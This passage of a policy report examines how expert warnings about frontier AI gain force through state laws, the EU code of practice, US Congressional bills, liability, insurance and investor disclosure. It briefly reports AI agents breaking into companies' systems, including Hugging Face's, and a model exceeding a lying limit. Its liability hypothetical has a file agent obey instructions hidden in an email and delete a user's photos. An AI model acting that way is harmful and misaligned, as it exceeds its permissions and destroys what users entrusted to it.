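Expert warnings can still gain some force through a company's own promises. If scientists publish a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a company's framework commits it to running that test before every release, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company skips it. xAI did not risk such a penalty when it exceeded its own published limit on lying in 2025. But a company can avoid the risk by promising little, or by changing its framework and publishing its reasons. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover.

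New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, preferred the version that the state's legislature passed that year, which would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Under that wording, a lawyer for the state could have used an expert warning about a model as evidence that releasing it was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53, so a warning now has about as little force in New York as in California.

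Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. An expert warning that a company's framework is inadequate would give auditors a reason to withhold approval if they judge the framework's adequacy, but they could disregard the warning if they check only whether the company followed the framework.

### The European code of practice

Outside experts have a more definite role in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that sets out how to do this. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting.

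Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has to convince the Commission by other means. Most leading Western developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories to the code promise to look for outside information about each serious risk, for example through literature reviews and expert interviews. A company that overlooked a well-known published warning would struggle to show that it had looked properly. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million.

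The Act also sets up a panel of independent scientists, which can formally alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. No other rule in force links an expert warning so directly to legal action on a company's product. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it may hesitate to confront American companies while the US government objects to European technology rules.

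### The bills before Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What a company must do | How an expert warning could count |
|---|---|---|---|
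| FRONTIER (Representative Lori Trahan) | Private verifiers | Satisfy a verifier, with no binding federal safety standards | It gives a verifier a reason to reject the company's safety measures |
| MONITOR (Senator Adam Schiff) | Private verifiers | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | It gives an official a reason to refuse approval |
| SAFE AI (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Meet safety standards that the government sets | It can shape the standards themselves |

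Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see its lack of fixed standards as a strength. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensed verifiers can adapt as knowledge changes, because under the bill they judge whether a company's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. That could let a good new study influence decisions within months. But a verifier that depends on AI companies for business may be slow to accept a study they don't like. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, legislators had also considered protecting verifiers from lawsuits, which would have removed one penalty for ignoring a warning.

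Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a required government check before release binds companies only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It also thought government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones, because they would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

Under the SAFE AI Act, regulators might have to respond to expert warnings. A US agency making a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important problem. If the regulator sets its standards this way, scientists could submit their warning as a comment, and officials could not simply ignore it as they can an open letter. Companies could use the same procedure to challenge or delay a standard.

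The bill is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of AI. Hashim and colleagues report that the regulator could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require them to maintain human oversight. Together, these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to stop dangerous models almost immediately.

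Sponsors of the bills cite the experts. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, Beyer mentions "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" alongside recent AI incidents. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress must heed the experts and executives.

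The link is clearest in a smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which George Whitesides's office presented as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of July 2026. The bill would have a government centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves. This would give officials information, which is less than the international tools the employees requested. Congress has not passed the bill.

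The summer's hacking incidents are again the main rival cause. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate calling for binding federal standards, and listed the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts first among its reasons (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). It also asked Congress not to override stronger state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a federal draft in June could have overridden all three states' laws. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The coalition may have contributed to this change, but Democrats also won control of Congress between September and December.

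### A defence that a published warning can defeat

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, damaged their property or destroyed personal data. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

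A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what knowledge was available, so the company cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. The old directive contained the same defence, and in a 1997 case against the United Kingdom the EU's Court of Justice held that knowledge counts against a manufacturer only if it was accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, wrote that even one isolated scientific opinion that a product might be dangerous is enough to make the risk foreseeable. Courts need not follow Tesauro's opinion, but it gives a good argument to any claimant who can find a warning.

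Suppose that in January 2027 three academics publish a paper showing that a common design of AI agent for managing people's files will sometimes obey instructions hidden in an email and delete everything it can reach. The paper also describes a test for the flaw. In March a company starts selling an agent of this design in Ireland. In May a customer's agent reads a malicious email and deletes 20 years of family photographs.

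The customer sues for the cost of restoring them. The company replies that no user had reported the problem and that nobody could have known about it. She produces the paper, which was public two months before the agent went on sale and described how to find the flaw. The defence fails, even if nobody at the company had read the paper.

Even if the paper had come out in April, after the product's launch, the defence would probably still fail, because the directive also counts knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer controls the product. A company that can update its agent over the internet usually has that control.

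The warning's content matters more. If the academics had written only that AI agents could be dangerous, the company could argue that this would not have helped anyone find the flaw. The customer must also prove that the agent was defective, though a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses.

The directive has large gaps for frontier risks. It compensates people, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. EU countries may also deny manufacturers the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. Where they do, an expert warning would be less useful to claimants because they would not need it to defeat the defence.

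### Negligence in American courts

In the United States, someone harmed by frontier AI would often have to prove negligence. Learned Hand, the judge in the *T.J. Hooper* tugboat case, later proposed a formula for negligence. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the chance of harm without the precaution and *L* is the size of the harm. A self-interested lender would make a similar calculation, except that here *L* covers the harm to everyone else.

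An expert warning can change *P*, the probability of an accident that a company could reasonably assume. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and an accident would cause $2 billion of damage. If the company reasonably put the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm was $2 million and skipping the precaution was defensible. If researchers had published good evidence that the chance was 1 in 100, the expected harm was $20 million and the company looks careless. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they weigh the risk against the burden of the precaution in much the same way.

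A victim's lawyer can usually show jurors a published warning as evidence that the company had notice of the danger. To prove that the warning was correct, the lawyer generally needs an expert witness whose methods the judge finds reliable. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have made notice easier to prove by signing the 2023 extinction statement, because a lawyer could present their signatures as evidence of what the companies knew. The companies would answer that a sentence about extinction did not alert them to a specific flaw in one of their models.

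Outside warnings are useful in court partly because companies have a reason to avoid recording dangers themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible flaw may later help an opposing lawyer. Companies that discourage such emails still cannot stop outsiders from publishing warnings.

Some proposals would make developers liable regardless of fault. A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would hold them liable for catastrophic harm from frontier models without proof of negligence or defect. The SAFE AI Act would hold them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Victims would then have little need for expert warnings in court, but developers would have more reason to read them before any harm occurred.

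The Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability would lead laboratories to focus on making their systems safe, whereas a compliance rule leads them to focus on meeting a checklist. It considers the strongest objection to be that strict liability would inhibit innovation, and replies that developers would pay only for harm they cause. That reply is incomplete, because developers receive only part of the benefit from a useful model but would pay for all of the harm.

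No form of liability works well for the worst outcomes. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it. If AI caused human extinction, as some signatories fear it could, no one would be left to bring a claim.

### Insurers that leave AI out

Some insurers are excluding AI losses from their policies instead of charging more to customers who ignore experts' advice. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, although AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusion. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

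Insurers are especially wary of losses that happen at the same time. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, worth roughly $100 million, and set its premiums accordingly. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone once a century, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in the year the model fails.

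Experts who warn that many businesses depend on a few models are describing this risk, and an exclusion is a reasonable response. An exclusion makes using AI more expensive for a hospital or bank, which must now bear the loss itself and may ask a developer harder questions. But an insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to care how carefully the customer uses it or to offer a discount for following experts' advice. Since 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has instead tried tying insurance to a safety standard for AI agents. Experts have far more to gain from insurance with conditions than from exclusions, but insurers may never offer it for the largest risks.

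### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must tell investors about the main risks to their business. This duty applies to Google's parent company and Meta, and has applied to Anthropic since it listed its shares in November 2026. A company that leaves out an important risk may face a lawsuit from investors if its share price falls.

Under securities law, an expert warning has most force when it shows that harm is already happening. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Facebook had misled them by describing the misuse of people's data as a possibility when it had already happened. If researchers showed that a company's model was already breaking into other systems, the company would risk a similar claim by calling this a possibility in a filing.

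Disclosing a harm that has not happened yet tends to protect the company, because investors will find it hard to argue that it hid the danger after it listed the experts' warning among its risks. Microsoft warned investors as early as 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed, and it kept expanding its AI business. The duty to disclose protects shareholders, and a risk can be grave for the public without being large for them.

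### The objection that nobody has seen the harm

Opponents of frontier AI rules often say that the evidence is too thin to justify them. This objection helped defeat California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, assess its risks before release, and undergo outside audits, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

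Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Other experts opposed it, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Several members of Congress from California wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous. Because experts disagreed and technology companies lobbied against the bill, it is hard to tell how much his concern about evidence influenced his decision.

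Casper and colleagues reply that limited evidence is sometimes a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. The researchers accept that uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule. A process rule, such as a duty to register models or report incidents, is usually less burdensome and produces the missing evidence.

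They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are harder to measure than others. A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5 per cent a year, there would still be an 86 per cent chance of three years in a row without one.

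Demands for more evidence can serve a company's interests, as they did for the tobacco industry. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen academics behind a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

Events in California fit the distinction between the two kinds of rule. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li to advise him. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which contains all three. That puts this commissioned expert review at step five on the scale of uptake, though Newsom had chosen the experts after rejecting a stronger bill. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several states' bills had shifted towards transparency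 and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Process rules help less with the requests that frontier experts care about most. A pause, a limit on the pace of research and a ban on superintelligence are all substantive rules, so even by Casper and colleagues' reasoning a government could postpone them for lack of evidence. Process rules would instead make later warnings easier to act on. One of the paper's proposals would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a judge could see if one laboratory had skipped an expert-recommended test that a competitor had run. None of the seven jurisdictions the paper examined had such a rule in February 2025.

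By late 2026 the objection was weaker for one kind of danger, because AI agents had broken into real companies' systems and the legislators behind the new bills could cite those break-ins. The evidence that AI might cause human extinction was still indirect, and a rule-maker who insists on seeing that harm first will never have a reason to act.
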